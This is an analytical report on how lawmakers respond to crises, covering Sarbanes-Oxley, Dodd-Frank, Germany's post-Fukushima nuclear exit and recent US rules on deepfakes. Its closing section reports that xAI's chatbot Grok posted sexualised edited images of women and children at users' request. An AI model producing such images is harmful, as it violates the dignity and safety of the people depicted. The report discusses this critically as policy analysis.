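Internal controls are procedures that prevent theft and false records, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment. A 1977 law already required public companies to have them. Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires managers to report on whether the controls work, and requires the auditor of a larger company to give its own opinion. A company may leave a weakness unfixed if it tells investors about it.

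Coates and Srinivasan describe a study of 733 companies that disclosed serious weaknesses. Fifty-nine percent had fixed them within a year, but 30 percent were still reporting the same weakness after three years. Investors seem to use these disclosures, because share prices fell by an average of 0.95 percent when they were made.

The larger problem is that companies often fail to report weaknesses. Only 32.4 percent of the companies that later had to make significant corrections to their accounts had warned investors. These companies were more likely than the others to face lawsuits and SEC penalties after the correction, probably because their managers couldn't say they had been unaware of the problem. Section 404 therefore gives some managers a reason to keep quiet. It might have done little anyway at WorldCom, where the finance chief himself ordered the false entries.

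Section 404 was also the most expensive part of the Act, at least at first. After loud complaints, the PCAOB replaced its original standard in 2007 with one that let auditors concentrate on the most important risks. Most companies that responded to an SEC survey said the changes had cut their costs by at least 25 percent a year. Congress had given the board the power to replace the standard, so the Act included a way to correct one of its mistakes.

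### The defence of Sarbanes-Oxley

Romano's critics accept that Congress was in a hurry. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, calls the drafting uneven but considers most of the rules improvements. He thinks the attacks on the Act were so fierce partly because it contradicted a theory, popular among law professors, that companies and states will develop good rules by competing with each other. Prentice and Spence (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, dispute the claim that Congress did substantial harm by acting in haste. In *High Cost of SOX Pays Dividend*, a later summary of the research, Prentice says the Act improved the quantity and quality of corporate disclosure but warns that the studies are neither unanimous nor conclusive.

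Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on Sarbanes-Oxley and concluded that nobody could yet say whether its benefits exceeded its costs. Companies' accounts seemed to have become more reliable after the Act, but the evidence that the Act was responsible was weak. Its benefits are also harder to measure than costs such as audit fees, because researchers would have to estimate how many frauds it prevented.

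The review found evidence against some of the more alarming claims about costs. More small companies left the stock market after 2002, and critics blamed the Act. But those that went private had a median market value of only $23 million, and the SEC never required companies worth less than $75 million to obtain the auditor's opinion under section 404. Britain had a similar trend without the Act. New share offerings by small American companies collapsed in 2001, a year too early for the Act to be the cause.

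John Coates, who co-wrote the review, defended the Act more strongly before a House subcommittee in June 2025. In *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, Coates (2025) says that corrections to published accounts first rose, as auditors looked harder, and then fell as companies improved their controls. He also says that audit fees stayed nearly flat from 2012 to 2021 after inflation, and that there is "no serious debate" about whether the PCAOB has improved auditing. One would expect these trends if the Act worked, but other things changed over the same years, which is the weakness his own review identified.

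Coates's argument about new share offerings is weaker. He says the record number in 2021 disproves the claim that the Act impedes them. But in 2012 Congress had excused most newly listed companies from the auditor's opinion for up to five years, so the 2021 record is little evidence of how the full requirements would have affected offerings.

### The 2008 crisis

Dodd-Frank followed a much larger disaster. In the early 2000s American lenders gave mortgages to many people who could barely afford them, and banks packaged the mortgages into securities for investors around the world. Many financial companies bought these securities with money borrowed for only a few days or weeks. When house prices fell, the companies' lenders refused to renew these short-term loans.

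In September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two federally chartered companies that bought or guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, went bankrupt later that month, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities and could not provide the collateral it owed.

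President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. Congress had much more time than in 2002, but it still acted before the commission it had created to find the causes of the crisis issued its report in January 2011.

### Provisions that addressed the crisis

When Lehman was failing, officials had to choose between an ordinary bankruptcy, which could spread panic, and a rescue with public money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) could take over a failing bank and wind it down, but it had no such power over an investment bank or an insurer. Dodd-Frank gave it that power for any financial company whose collapse would threaten the wider system. Shareholders and creditors are supposed to bear the losses.

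This *resolution authority* fits the event closely. It is less clear whether it fits the risk, because the government never used it in its first 15 years and it takes effect only once a company is in serious trouble. Gorton and Zhang (2025) argue in *Why Financial Crises Recur* that lawmakers repeatedly fail to understand that banks and similar companies differ from other businesses in relying on short-term debt that creditors can suddenly withdraw. Creditors who expect to lose money in a government takeover have a good reason to withdraw first. Resolution authority could therefore make a collapse less damaging without making a run less likely.

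Dodd-Frank also changed the rules for *derivatives*, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Companies had often traded these contracts privately, so a company that bought protection from AIG would lose it if AIG failed. The Act requires companies to put many standard contracts through a clearinghouse, which collects collateral from both sides as prices change and pays one side if the other can't.

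A critic writing for Law & Liberty calls Dodd-Frank's clearinghouse requirement a solution to a "non-problem", which is hard to reconcile with the AIG rescue. A fairer criticism is that many of AIG's contracts were too unusual for a clearinghouse to handle. For those, a separate rule in the Act matters more, because it makes dealers collect collateral on contracts that don't go through a clearinghouse. The critic is more persuasive in arguing that if most contracts pass through a few clearinghouses, the government may have to rescue one of them in the next crisis.

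Regulating these contracts was an old idea. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the federal agency for futures trading, asked whether private derivatives needed stricter rules. Like Levitt, she had seen a danger before it became a disaster, but Congress stopped her agency from acting.

### Provisions that did not

Section 1502 of Dodd-Frank requires public companies to report whether certain metals in their products, such as tin and gold, come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours. It is meant to stop armed groups there from funding war with mining profits, which may be a worthy aim but is unrelated to the American mortgage crisis. Members of Congress had introduced separate bills on this in 2009, and Senator Sam Brownback got a version of them into the financial bill.

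The limit on debit-card fees has a similar history. When a customer pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the customer's bank. Retailers had complained about card fees for years, and Senator Richard Durbin had already proposed legislation on them. His amendment to Dodd-Frank required the Federal Reserve to limit the debit fees that large banks receive, and the resulting cap roughly halved the average fee. High debit-card fees did not cause the crisis, and if anything they gave banks a steady income.

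Neither provision fits the event or the underlying risk, and both are much clearer cases of opportunism than anything in Sarbanes-Oxley. But this opportunism doesn't require a crisis. Legislators also attach unrelated measures to budget bills and any other bill that is almost certain to pass, and the crisis created another such bill.

Dodd-Frank also did little about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac beyond ordering the Treasury to study the options, although by 2010 the government was supporting them with well over $100 billion of public money. Congress had already given the two companies a new regulator in July 2008, before the worst of the crisis. The commission's majority decided that they had contributed to the crisis without being a primary cause, while one dissenting member put federal housing policy at the centre of it. On either account they were a large part of the mortgage system, and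 they were still under government control in 2025.

This omission is hard to blame on haste. Almost everyone in Congress knew about the problem, but any solution might have made mortgages more expensive while house prices were still falling. Dibadj (2013), in *Dodd-Frank*, similarly compares the whole statute with four causes of the crisis and finds it "more of an intricate reaction to our last financial crisis" than an attempt to fix basic flaws in regulation.

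### Romano's iron law

Romano later extended her argument from Sarbanes-Oxley to financial law in general. Her *iron law* holds that Congress always responds to a financial crisis by increasing regulation, and that the new rules pile up because they are hard to remove. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, she expects the results to be bad because legislators who want to be re-elected have to act before anyone knows what went wrong, so they use proposals that are already available. She adds that finance changes quickly, so even a good rule may soon be out of date.

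Congress could deal with its ignorance by leaving the details to expert agencies. Dodd-Frank, which is 848 pages long, called for 400 sets of rules and 87 studies. Romano doubts that Congress delegated to get better information, because the deadlines were impossible. Agencies had missed 104 of them by the Act's first anniversary. She thinks it more likely that legislators wanted credit for acting while leaving someone else to take the blame. She may be right about their motives, but delegation can still produce better rules, as it did when the PCAOB revised the audit standard under section 404.

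In a study of 25 banking laws, Romano found that Congress passes them more often around crises. Romano also tested the iron law's claim about their content. The average crisis law contained 1,220 restrictive words such as "shall" and "must", compared with 339 in the laws from normal times. Only ten of the laws were crisis laws, so a single very long one like Dodd-Frank can raise the average a great deal. But Romano found that banking regulations grew between 2.5 and 6.7 times faster in the year or two after a crisis law than after other laws.

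Banking regulation doesn't always grow fastest after a crisis. After the failures of savings banks in the 1980s, the restrictive language in banking regulations grew by only 2.4 percent a year, compared with 11 or 12 percent around the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis. It also grew by more than 10 percent a year from 1961 to 1976, when there was no financial crisis and Congress passed only one important banking law.

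Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, tested the related claim that Congress passes major financial laws only in crises. They used citations to rank laws by importance, much as a search engine ranks web pages. The claim held strongly for securities law, which covers shares and the companies that issue them, but much less so for banking law. They therefore advise reformers not to wait for a crisis before proposing changes to banking.

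Romano rejects their list of banking laws as unsuitable for testing her theory. The two results are easier to reconcile than her objection suggests, because a crisis can make a banking law much more likely in a given year even if most banking laws pass in other years. Her own list includes 15 laws passed in normal times. It leaves out Sarbanes-Oxley, which applies to all kinds of public companies, so her test does not directly cover the law that started the argument.

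Neither study measures whether a law was good. A useless rule can contain the word "must" just as a useful one can, and people may cite a bad law as often as a good one. Romano acknowledges that more regulation isn't necessarily bad policy. The Banking Act of 1933 shows how little counts of words or citations can reveal, because the same Congress, responding to the same crisis, put two provisions in it that were later judged differently. One created deposit insurance, which the Roosevelt administration accepted grudgingly under political pressure and which Gorton and Zhang credit with decades of stability. The other separated ordinary banking from investment banking, and Romano complains that Congress took decades to repeal it after its faults were widely accepted.

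### Coffee's reply

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, agrees that reform follows crashes but draws the opposite lesson. He notes that investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, while the financial industry is rich and united, so the industry usually gets its way. A crash makes the public angry enough for an ambitious politician to organise the investors' side and pass a law. Then the anger fades, regulators apply the law half-heartedly, and Congress weakens it. Coffee calls this cycle the *regulatory sine curve*. If he is right, a Congress that waited for calm would not pass reform at all.

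He accepts that crisis laws often contain mistakes, but says the mistakes usually disappear quickly in the second half of the cycle. He worries more that one company's failure will bring down others, because nobody has a strong interest in preventing it. Even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks, since stricter limits could mean less lending and fewer jobs.

Romano's figures are a poor test of Coffee's sine curve. They seem to contradict it, since the number of restrictive words in banking regulations rose from 363 at the start of the Great Depression to 29,288 at the start of the 2008 crisis, with only a few short dips. But a regulator can stop enforcing the rules or exempt the companies that matter most, and the word count would barely change in either case.

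Dodd-Frank's later history gives him some support. Coffee (2018) argues in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* that the reaction against it came faster than after earlier crises. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced the strictest federal supervision until Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023 after its customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's own review partly blamed the looser approach that followed the 2018 law, though it also criticised the bank's managers and supervisors.

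Sarbanes-Oxley fits the theory less well. Coates and Srinivasan found that it had barely changed after more than a decade, and the most important change, to the audit standard under section 404, corrected a real fault.

### Should crisis laws expire?

Romano proposes putting a *sunset clause* in financial laws passed during a crisis, so that they expire on a set date unless Congress renews them. By then Congress should know what caused the crisis and how the new rules have worked. She would also let regulators grant exemptions and try out rules on a small scale.

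Her case depends on Congress being slow to fix mistakes. One of her examples is the eight years it took to exempt the smallest companies from the auditor's opinion under section 404, but those companies never had to comply because the SEC kept postponing the requirement. Her example of the 1933 separation of commercial and investment banking, which lasted until 1999, is much stronger.

The main objection to sunset clauses, which follows from Coffee's theory, is that they give the industry a second chance to defeat a law after the public has stopped paying attention. Suppose that five years after a crisis the House, the Senate and the president each have an even chance of supporting a law, and decide independently. Repealing an ordinary law takes all three, so the law has an 87.5 percent chance of surviving. Renewing an expiring law also takes all three, so its chance of surviving is only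 12.5 percent, whether the law is good or bad.

The three decisions aren't really independent, and the industry doesn't always want less regulation. Romano quotes the former head of Goldman Sachs as saying that heavy regulation acted as "a bit of a moat" because it made it hard for new competitors to enter the business. Congress may keep renewing an expiring law that benefits a powerful industry. In 2002 it passed a temporary programme to share the cost of terrorism with insurers and property owners, and it has renewed the programme four times. Sunset clauses are therefore likely to favour laws with well-organised supporters, whether or not the laws work.

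A compulsory review without an expiry date would avoid much of this problem. Congress would have to hear the evidence by a certain date, but the law would stay in force unless Congress voted to change it. The weakness is that Congress could hold a hearing and then do nothing. That seems the smaller danger for a rule against rare disasters, because after a few quiet years people may decide they no longer need the rule, even if it is why those years were quiet.

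### Where the two laws stand in 2026

Both statutes are still in force in 2026. In 2020 the SEC excused more small and medium-sized companies from the auditor's opinion under section 404, over the objections of many investors. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure didn't belong in a budget bill, and Congress dropped it.

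Congress has cut back Dodd-Frank more than Sarbanes-Oxley. Besides the 2018 change for banks, in 2025 it cut by almost half the maximum funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the Act created. The provisions on resolution authority, derivatives clearing, Congolese minerals and debit cards remain law. However, SEC staff said in 2017 that they would not pursue companies that skipped the most demanding part of the minerals report.

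## Germany's decision to leave nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Less than five months later Germany had enacted a law to close all its reactors, although such a tsunami is practically impossible there. People dread nuclear accidents more than most hazards. Critics see the law as a frightened response to the wrong danger, because coal replaced much of the lost electricity and coal smoke kills people every year. Defenders reply that Germany had decided to give up nuclear power a decade earlier, and that Fukushima only ended a brief attempt to change that plan.

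### From the 2002 law to the last closures

Germans were already protesting against nuclear plants in the 1970s, and fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached much of the country in 1986. The Greens, who had campaigned against nuclear power since the party was founded in 1980, joined a federal government led by the Social Democrats (SPD) in 1998. The new government and the power companies negotiated a gradual exit from nuclear power.

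The resulting law of 2002 gave each plant a fixed amount of electricity that it could still generate, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). Owners could transfer part of an old plant's allowance to a newer one, but a plant had to close once it had used up its allowance. The law set no end date, but a study published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the SPD, put the likely end at 2022.

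In December 2010 a new coalition under Chancellor Angela Merkel, of the Christian Democrats (CDU), extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, moving the last closures to the late 2030s.

On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident, Merkel's government and the premiers of the states with nuclear plants agreed to shut the seven oldest reactors for three months while experts reviewed the safety of all 17 German reactors. An eighth, Krümmel, was also offline. About 250,000 people joined anti-nuclear protests in the following weeks.

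On 27 March voters in Baden-Württemberg, a rich southern state with its own reactors, ended almost 58 years of CDU rule, and the Greens went on to lead a state government for the first time. The result gave Merkel's party good reason to fear losing votes if the reactors were restarted, although a dispute over a railway station in Stuttgart had also hurt the CDU. The moratorium came before the election, so the result can't explain it.

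The statute of 31 July 2011 cancelled the extension and gave every reactor a closing date. The eight reactors already offline never restarted, and the other nine had to close in stages by the end of 2022. People had expected the same end date under the 2002 law, so most of the phase-out plan predated Fukushima. During the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, parliament let the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023.

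### The accident and the German reactors

The tsunami flooded Fukushima's emergency power supply. Without power the operators couldn't cool the reactors, and three cores melted. An inquiry by Japan's parliament later blamed regulators who had grown too close to the company that ran the plant. No German law could have prevented this, so how well Germany's phase-out law fit the disaster depends on whether German plants had the same weaknesses.

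The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of experts that advises the German government, spent two months reviewing the country's nuclear plants after Fukushima. The Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants* summarises the results. Fukushima's design was inadequate for a tsunami of a size expected about once in 1,000 years. German designs allowed for floods expected once in 100,000 years and earthquakes expected once in 10,000 years. Every German plant also had at least one more outside power supply than Fukushima and more emergency generators, at least two of which were protected against external impacts.

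The panel then graded how well each plant would cope with events more severe than it was designed for, including a complete power cut and a plane crash. The Local, an English-language news site, reported at the time that no plant earned the highest grade on every criterion. However, the panel didn't find Fukushima's deficiencies at any of the plants. Older plants were not consistently worse, because their owners had added separate emergency systems.

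These results are hard to reconcile with closing the seven oldest reactors. The government had said in March that it would decide their future based on the safety checks, according to *Testing times* (2011) by the German public broadcaster DW. But the panel's report made no specific recommendation on whether to close them, according to Umweltbundesamt's *RSK publishes safety review report*.

The review didn't prove the reactors safe, either. The panel had no time to derive its grading criteria from scientific analysis and mostly had to postulate them. It also assumed that every plant matched its licence and that the owners had made all the improvements earlier inspections called for, so it could have missed the kind of neglect that causes accidents.

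### The Ethics Commission

Merkel also appointed the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, whose 17 members included a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, a trade union leader and the sociologist Ulrich Beck. Eight weeks later, its report *Germany's energy transition* (2011) recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade.

The commission wrote that the risks of nuclear energy "have not changed since Fukushima" and that only the perception of them had. But one of its explanations for the new perception concerns the risk itself. Safety calculations assume a maximum wave height or earthquake strength, and at Fukushima the assumption was wrong. If engineers in Japan could make such a mistake, people had reason to trust German calculations a little less, even for plants that no tsunami could reach.

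The members disagreed about how to judge this kind of risk. Some rejected nuclear power outright. They argued that nobody can put a limit on the damage from the worst accident, and that society can't learn by trial and error as it does with road safety. They thought it was wrong to multiply such damage by a small probability and compare the result with the harm from coal. Others thought that every source of energy carries risks, and that these should be compared over the whole life cycle, by both probability and damage.

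Both groups could agree that reactors should close as soon as less risky sources could replace them. The commission added that Germany could not simply switch to fossil fuels or buy nuclear power from its neighbours. It also said the moratorium had shown that less risky sources could replace the 8.5 gigawatts of capacity then offline. But the moratorium had shown only that Germany could manage without those reactors for a few months. Whether the replacement was less risky depended on which other plants had increased their output.

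### The European stress tests

The European Union responded to the same accident with *stress tests*, which checked how nuclear plants would cope with extreme conditions. The tests covered external events, loss of power and cooling, and emergency response, according to *The European stress test in Germany*, from a government information portal. All of these had been problems in Japan. If the tests showed that a plant's generators were in a basement that could flood, the company could move them upstairs. That change would match the accident much more closely than a ban on nuclear power.

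The tests were less suited to the risk of nuclear accidents in general. Greens/EFA (2011), the Green group in the European Parliament, objected that they ignored ageing, the quality of parts such as pipes and valves, and how managers handled safety. The tests also had no criteria for deciding whether a plant was robust enough. The group was campaigning against nuclear power, but these were serious omissions, since neither Three Mile Island nor Chernobyl began with a natural disaster.

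Safety tests also help only if someone acts on the results. In 2014 the EU amended its nuclear safety directive to make national regulators more independent and to require regular reviews by experts from other member states. The first review covered the ageing of reactors.

Germany closed reactors and also took part in the stress tests, which made sense because nine of its reactors still had years to run.

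### What replaced the reactors

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) make the most detailed case against the exit in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*. They studied the ten reactors that Germany closed between 2011 and 2017. Using hourly data on demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants, they built a machine-learning model that predicted how much each plant would generate. They ran it for every hour of the period with and without the closures, and treated the difference as the effect of the exit.

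On average, nuclear output was 53.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year lower than it would have been, a fall of 38 percent. Hard coal supplied an extra 28.5 TWh, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and brown coal made up most of the rest. The economists then used each plant's emission rates and existing estimates of the health damage from coal plants to calculate that there were about 1,100 extra deaths a year. They valued each death at $7.9 million.

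| Effect of the closures | Cost in billions of dollars a year |
|---|---:|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per ton of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Less nuclear waste and accident risk | −0.2 |
| Total (the items are rounded) | 12.2 |

In the journal version of the paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Most of it still comes from deaths caused by air pollution.

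The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the 2020 draft and is less certain than it looks. A second method in the same draft, based on pollution measured near the power plants, put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion, or about 540 deaths at the same value per life. This method includes fewer pollutants and only the people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, so it probably misses some deaths. Because the two estimates differ so much, "several hundred a year" is a safer description than 1,100.

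Output from German coal plants stayed roughly constant from 2010 to 2017, while renewable capacity more than doubled and net exports of electricity grew from 3.5 to 33.5 TWh a year. If the reactors had kept running, the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power.

The objection is stronger if the exit caused some of the growth in renewables. After the decision, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30 to 35 percent of electricity. When Jarvis and colleagues credited the exit with that whole increase, about 30 TWh a year, the draft's total fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. The conclusion would change only if the exit caused much more of the growth than that.

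The harm to the climate is also open to doubt. German power plants belong to the EU's emissions trading system, which caps total emissions across many countries, so companies elsewhere may have had to cut their own emissions to offset some of the extra carbon.

### How likely would an accident have to be?

Germany's nuclear exit could be worth billions of dollars a year if it prevents a catastrophe. Assuming the reactors would otherwise have run until 2032, the 2011 decision reduces nuclear output over 21 years, which costs about $250 billion at $12 billion a year. The highest estimate of what Fukushima will cost Japan is about $750 billion, so the exit would break even if Germany faced a one-in-three chance of an accident on that scale during those 21 years. Using the published range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the break-even chance is roughly 10 to 25 percent.

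The real chance of such an accident in Germany was probably much lower. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's reactors together have a 50 percent chance of producing an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of those reactors. If they were as dangerous as the average, the chance over 21 years was at most about 1 percent, a tenth of what would have justified the exit even at its lowest published cost.

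A nuclear accident in Germany might have cost more than Fukushima, because most German reactors stood inland in a densely populated country, while the wind carried much of Fukushima's fallout over the Pacific. But to close the gap, a German accident would have to cost ten times as much as Fukushima, or $7.5 trillion, which is about twice Germany's annual economic output.

### The case for the exit

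Defenders can point out that Germany had already made the basic decision to leave nuclear power in 2002. Three energy companies, E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, challenged the 2011 statute in court and mostly lost. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) held that parliament could use Fukushima to speed up the exit "even without any new findings as to dangers". The court reasoned that such a risky technology depends on public acceptance, so lawmakers may give weight to an event that only makes people more aware of the risk.

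The court did require the government to compensate two of the companies for the electricity allowances from 2002 that they could no longer use, and some owners for investments they had made in their plants during the three months when the extension was in force. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion.

Germany had already legislated a nuclear phase-out in 2002, which affects how much of the exit's cost critics can attribute to Fukushima. Jarvis and colleagues compare the exit with a Germany in which all the reactors kept running, but under the 2002 law some would have closed in those years anyway. According to the court, three of the eight reactors that closed in 2011 had used up their 2002 allowances by October 2015. If a later government would have repealed the extension of reactor lifetimes even without an accident, the reaction to Fukushima cost less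 than the published estimate, and the rest of the cost is due to the 2002 decision.

Public opinion is better evidence than the 2002 law that the exit had democratic support, since an elected parliament also passed the extension of 2010. In a 2015 survey, four years after the accident, more than 81 percent of German residents supported the exit while they were paying heavily for renewable energy through their electricity bills.

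A second defence concerns *residual risk*, the danger that remains after every required precaution. Greens/EFA's *The European “Stress test” for Nuclear Power Plants* argues that accidents happen in advanced industrial countries too, and that a fire combined with human error and leaking pipes could do elsewhere what the tsunami did in Japan. This fair point explains why the Reactor Safety Commission's reassuring findings about floods didn't end the debate, but it supports only a modest change of mind. Fukushima raised the number of accidents at the top of the international severity scale from one to two, so someone relying on that record alone might have doubled their estimate of the risk. The worldwide estimate that Jarvis and colleagues cite already takes Fukushima into account.

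Nuclear waste was a reason to leave nuclear power long before 2011. In the 1970s, politicians chose the village of Gorleben as the site for a permanent waste store, but nobody ever built it. Gorleben came to symbolise the struggle against nuclear energy, which hundreds of thousands of people joined. Closing the reactors stops more waste from piling up, but Germany still has to dispose of what it already has.

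Counting the harm from nuclear waste makes little difference to the monetary result. Estimates of the harm from waste and accidents together range from €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour of nuclear power. Even if the harm were $30 per megawatt-hour, the exit would bring benefits of only $2 billion a year. People who agree with the Ethics Commission that some technologies leave "eternal burdens" will doubt that a price per megawatt-hour can measure what Germany owes to people living thousands of years from now.

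### What evidence could settle

Better data could narrow the dispute over deaths. Researchers could check whether people living near the coal plants that ran harder after 2011 died at higher rates than people near similar plants that didn't. Engineers could also examine the closed reactors as workers take them apart. Serious corrosion or faulty repairs would show that the 2011 reviews were too optimistic and that the accident risk was higher than critics of the exit assume. It will be harder to find out how much wind and solar power Germany would have built without the exit, because no comparable country kept its reactors under otherwise similar policies.

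None of this would persuade someone who rejects nuclear power outright, because the disagreement is about values rather than facts. Some people would accept several hundred scattered deaths a year to rule out a small chance of making a whole region uninhabitable, while others think a death from coal smoke matters as much as any other.

The Ethics Commission's joint recommendation was to close reactors as soon as less risky sources could replace them. From 2011 to 2017 coal was the main replacement, so by the commission's standard Germany closed the first reactors too early. It could have closed coal plants first, but it didn't pass a law to end coal power until 2020, and that law allows some plants to run until 2038.

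How well the 2011 statute fits the risk depends on which risk is meant. It removes almost all the danger of a reactor accident in Germany, including accidents unlike Fukushima, although neighboring France still runs 57 reactors. But it probably increased the overall risk of deaths from electricity generation for at least several years.

### The government's position in 2026

Germany's current chancellor, Friedrich Merz of the CDU, dislikes the exit but does not plan to reverse it. In January 2026 he told a business audience that it had been "a serious strategic mistake", as quoted in Foro Nuclear's *Germany's Chancellor Merz says the nuclear phaseout was a "huge mistake"* (2026). In March, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen also called the move away from nuclear power a strategic mistake. Merz replied that the German decision was "irreversible", according to Brussels Signal's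 *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026).

The obstacle to a return to nuclear power is at least partly political. According to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026), a reversal would need votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), with which Chancellor Friedrich Merz refuses to work. The SPD, now the junior partner in the coalition, opposes nuclear power. Its environment minister, Carsten Schneider, argues that a technology that still needs state support after 75 years isn't worth more subsidies. In May 2026, in a committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, the CDU and its Bavarian sister party voted with the SPD, the Greens and the Left to recommend rejecting an AfD motion on nuclear power.

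In June a group of former plant managers and other experts wrote to the government that reactivating German nuclear power was "technically feasible" (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026).

Small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build in factories, have little support from the people who would have to approve or pay for them. Officials in the economy ministry doubt that the reactors are ready for the market, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026). The head of RWE, Germany's largest electricity provider, has said that investing in them isn't yet feasible for a private company.

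The government is more interested in nuclear fuel. In November it was seeking a stake in Urenco, a uranium company that is no longer useful to E.ON and RWE because of the nuclear exit. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) reports that the government apparently wants the stake partly for military purposes.

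## What lawmakers enacted after deepfake and chatbot harms

AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of Fukushima or the 2008 financial crisis, but several smaller incidents have led to binding rules. Most of these rules address misuse or harm to children. For each rule, one can ask how well it fits the incident that prompted it and whether it puts any duty on the companies that train *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A rule against loss of control would probably have to affect how those companies train and test their models, or their *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company before or without public release.

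### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in which what sounded like President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid someone to clone the voice with commercial software. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore generally need a person's consent before using one. The ruling took effect immediately, and people who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 or more per call.

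The FCC could act quickly partly because it had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November. But its ruling matters less for calls like the one that prompted it. Kramer's message was a recording, and the 1991 Act already restricted recorded messages, whether a person or a machine had produced the voice. The ruling matters more for future calls in which AI systems hold live conversations, because those involve no recording.

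The authorities pursued the robocall case mainly under other laws. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number behind the calls, and the phone company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million. In 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. None of these laws put a duty on the company whose software cloned the voice.

### Faked nude images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

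In the autumn of 2023, male students at high schools in Texas and New Jersey used AI to turn photographs of girls they knew into fake nudes. One of the Texas victims, Elliston Berry, was 14. Her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to delete the images, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that June, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

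The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish a real or faked intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. The exact conditions differ for adults and children. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Act also gave platforms one year to set up a way for victims to request removal. A platform that receives a valid request must delete the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

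The 48-hour rule fits Berry's case closely. The criminal offence fits it less well, because federal prosecutors rarely charge children. Neither provision stops anyone from making a fake. The offence covers publishing and threats to publish, the platform's duty begins only when a victim complains, and the developers of "nudify" apps have no duty to change them.

Campaigners had wanted Congress to make publishing real intimate images a federal crime for most of a decade. Deepfakes helped get the law passed, much as Kingdon would predict, though here the old proposal and the new scandal involved the same kind of harm.

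The Act has more legal power than a purely symbolic law because it puts the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, in charge of the platform rules, but it provides no funds for enforcement. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* gives the civil penalty as up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 requests could owe about $53 million. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) reports that the agency's chairman wrote to more than a dozen companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, a week before the deadline. On 19 May 2026 the FTC (2026) began enforcement and opened a website for complaints.

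Platforms may delete too much under these rules. They risk a penalty if they leave up an image they should have removed, but the Act protects them from lawsuits if they remove a lawful image in good faith. The Act also sets no specific penalty for people who send false requests.

### The Grok images

Around the start of 2026, X users asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was already law, but platforms still had more than four months to set up the removal process it required. The Act also covers only nudity and sexual conduct, and many of the images showed people in bikinis or underwear.

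X blamed its users for sexual deepfakes made with Grok, warning that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). One could equally blame xAI for releasing an image editor without adequate safeguards. A law based on X's view would punish users but not the developer.

The main response in the U.S. Congress also targeted individuals. In January the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them.

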